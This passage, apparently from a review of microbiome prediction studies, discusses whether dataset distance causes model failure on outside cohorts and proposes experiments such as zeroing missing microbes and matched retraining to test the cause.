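The rest of the evidence shows that distance correlates with failure, which supports the claim that distance predicts failure but does not establish the cause. Research groups that share authors probably recruit similar people and process samples similarly, but they may also measure total microbes in the same way. The relation between microbial shares and the total could also differ between populations, which would produce the same pattern.

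Konnaris and colleagues came closest to testing the cause when they processed one cohort's sequencing data differently. The samples and measured totals stayed the same, but R² fell from about 0.31 to 0.12. This is good evidence that a change in the inputs alone can worsen the model's predictions, but it doesn't show how much of the failure on the 31 outside studies came from such changes.

Planting a fault would help to test whether gaps in coverage explain a model's failure. Researchers could take a cohort on which the model works, set the microbes missing from a particular outside study to zero, and see whether R² falls as far as it did in that study. They could then retrain two versions of the model, one with added samples from several outside studies and the other with equally many extra samples from the original cohort, and compare them on studies that neither was trained on.

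None of these five studies appears to have made that last comparison. The methods of Schultz and colleagues and of Pouget and colleagues don't identify a cause, so there was none to test. Lee and the SWIF(r) team retrained their models without a matched group of ordinary examples, and Konnaris and colleagues changed the inputs but didn't repair the model. Some of the studies described earlier went further, such as the census study that restored education to the data and the wrist study that added missing positions, but in both the researchers had created the gap themselves and knew what was missing.
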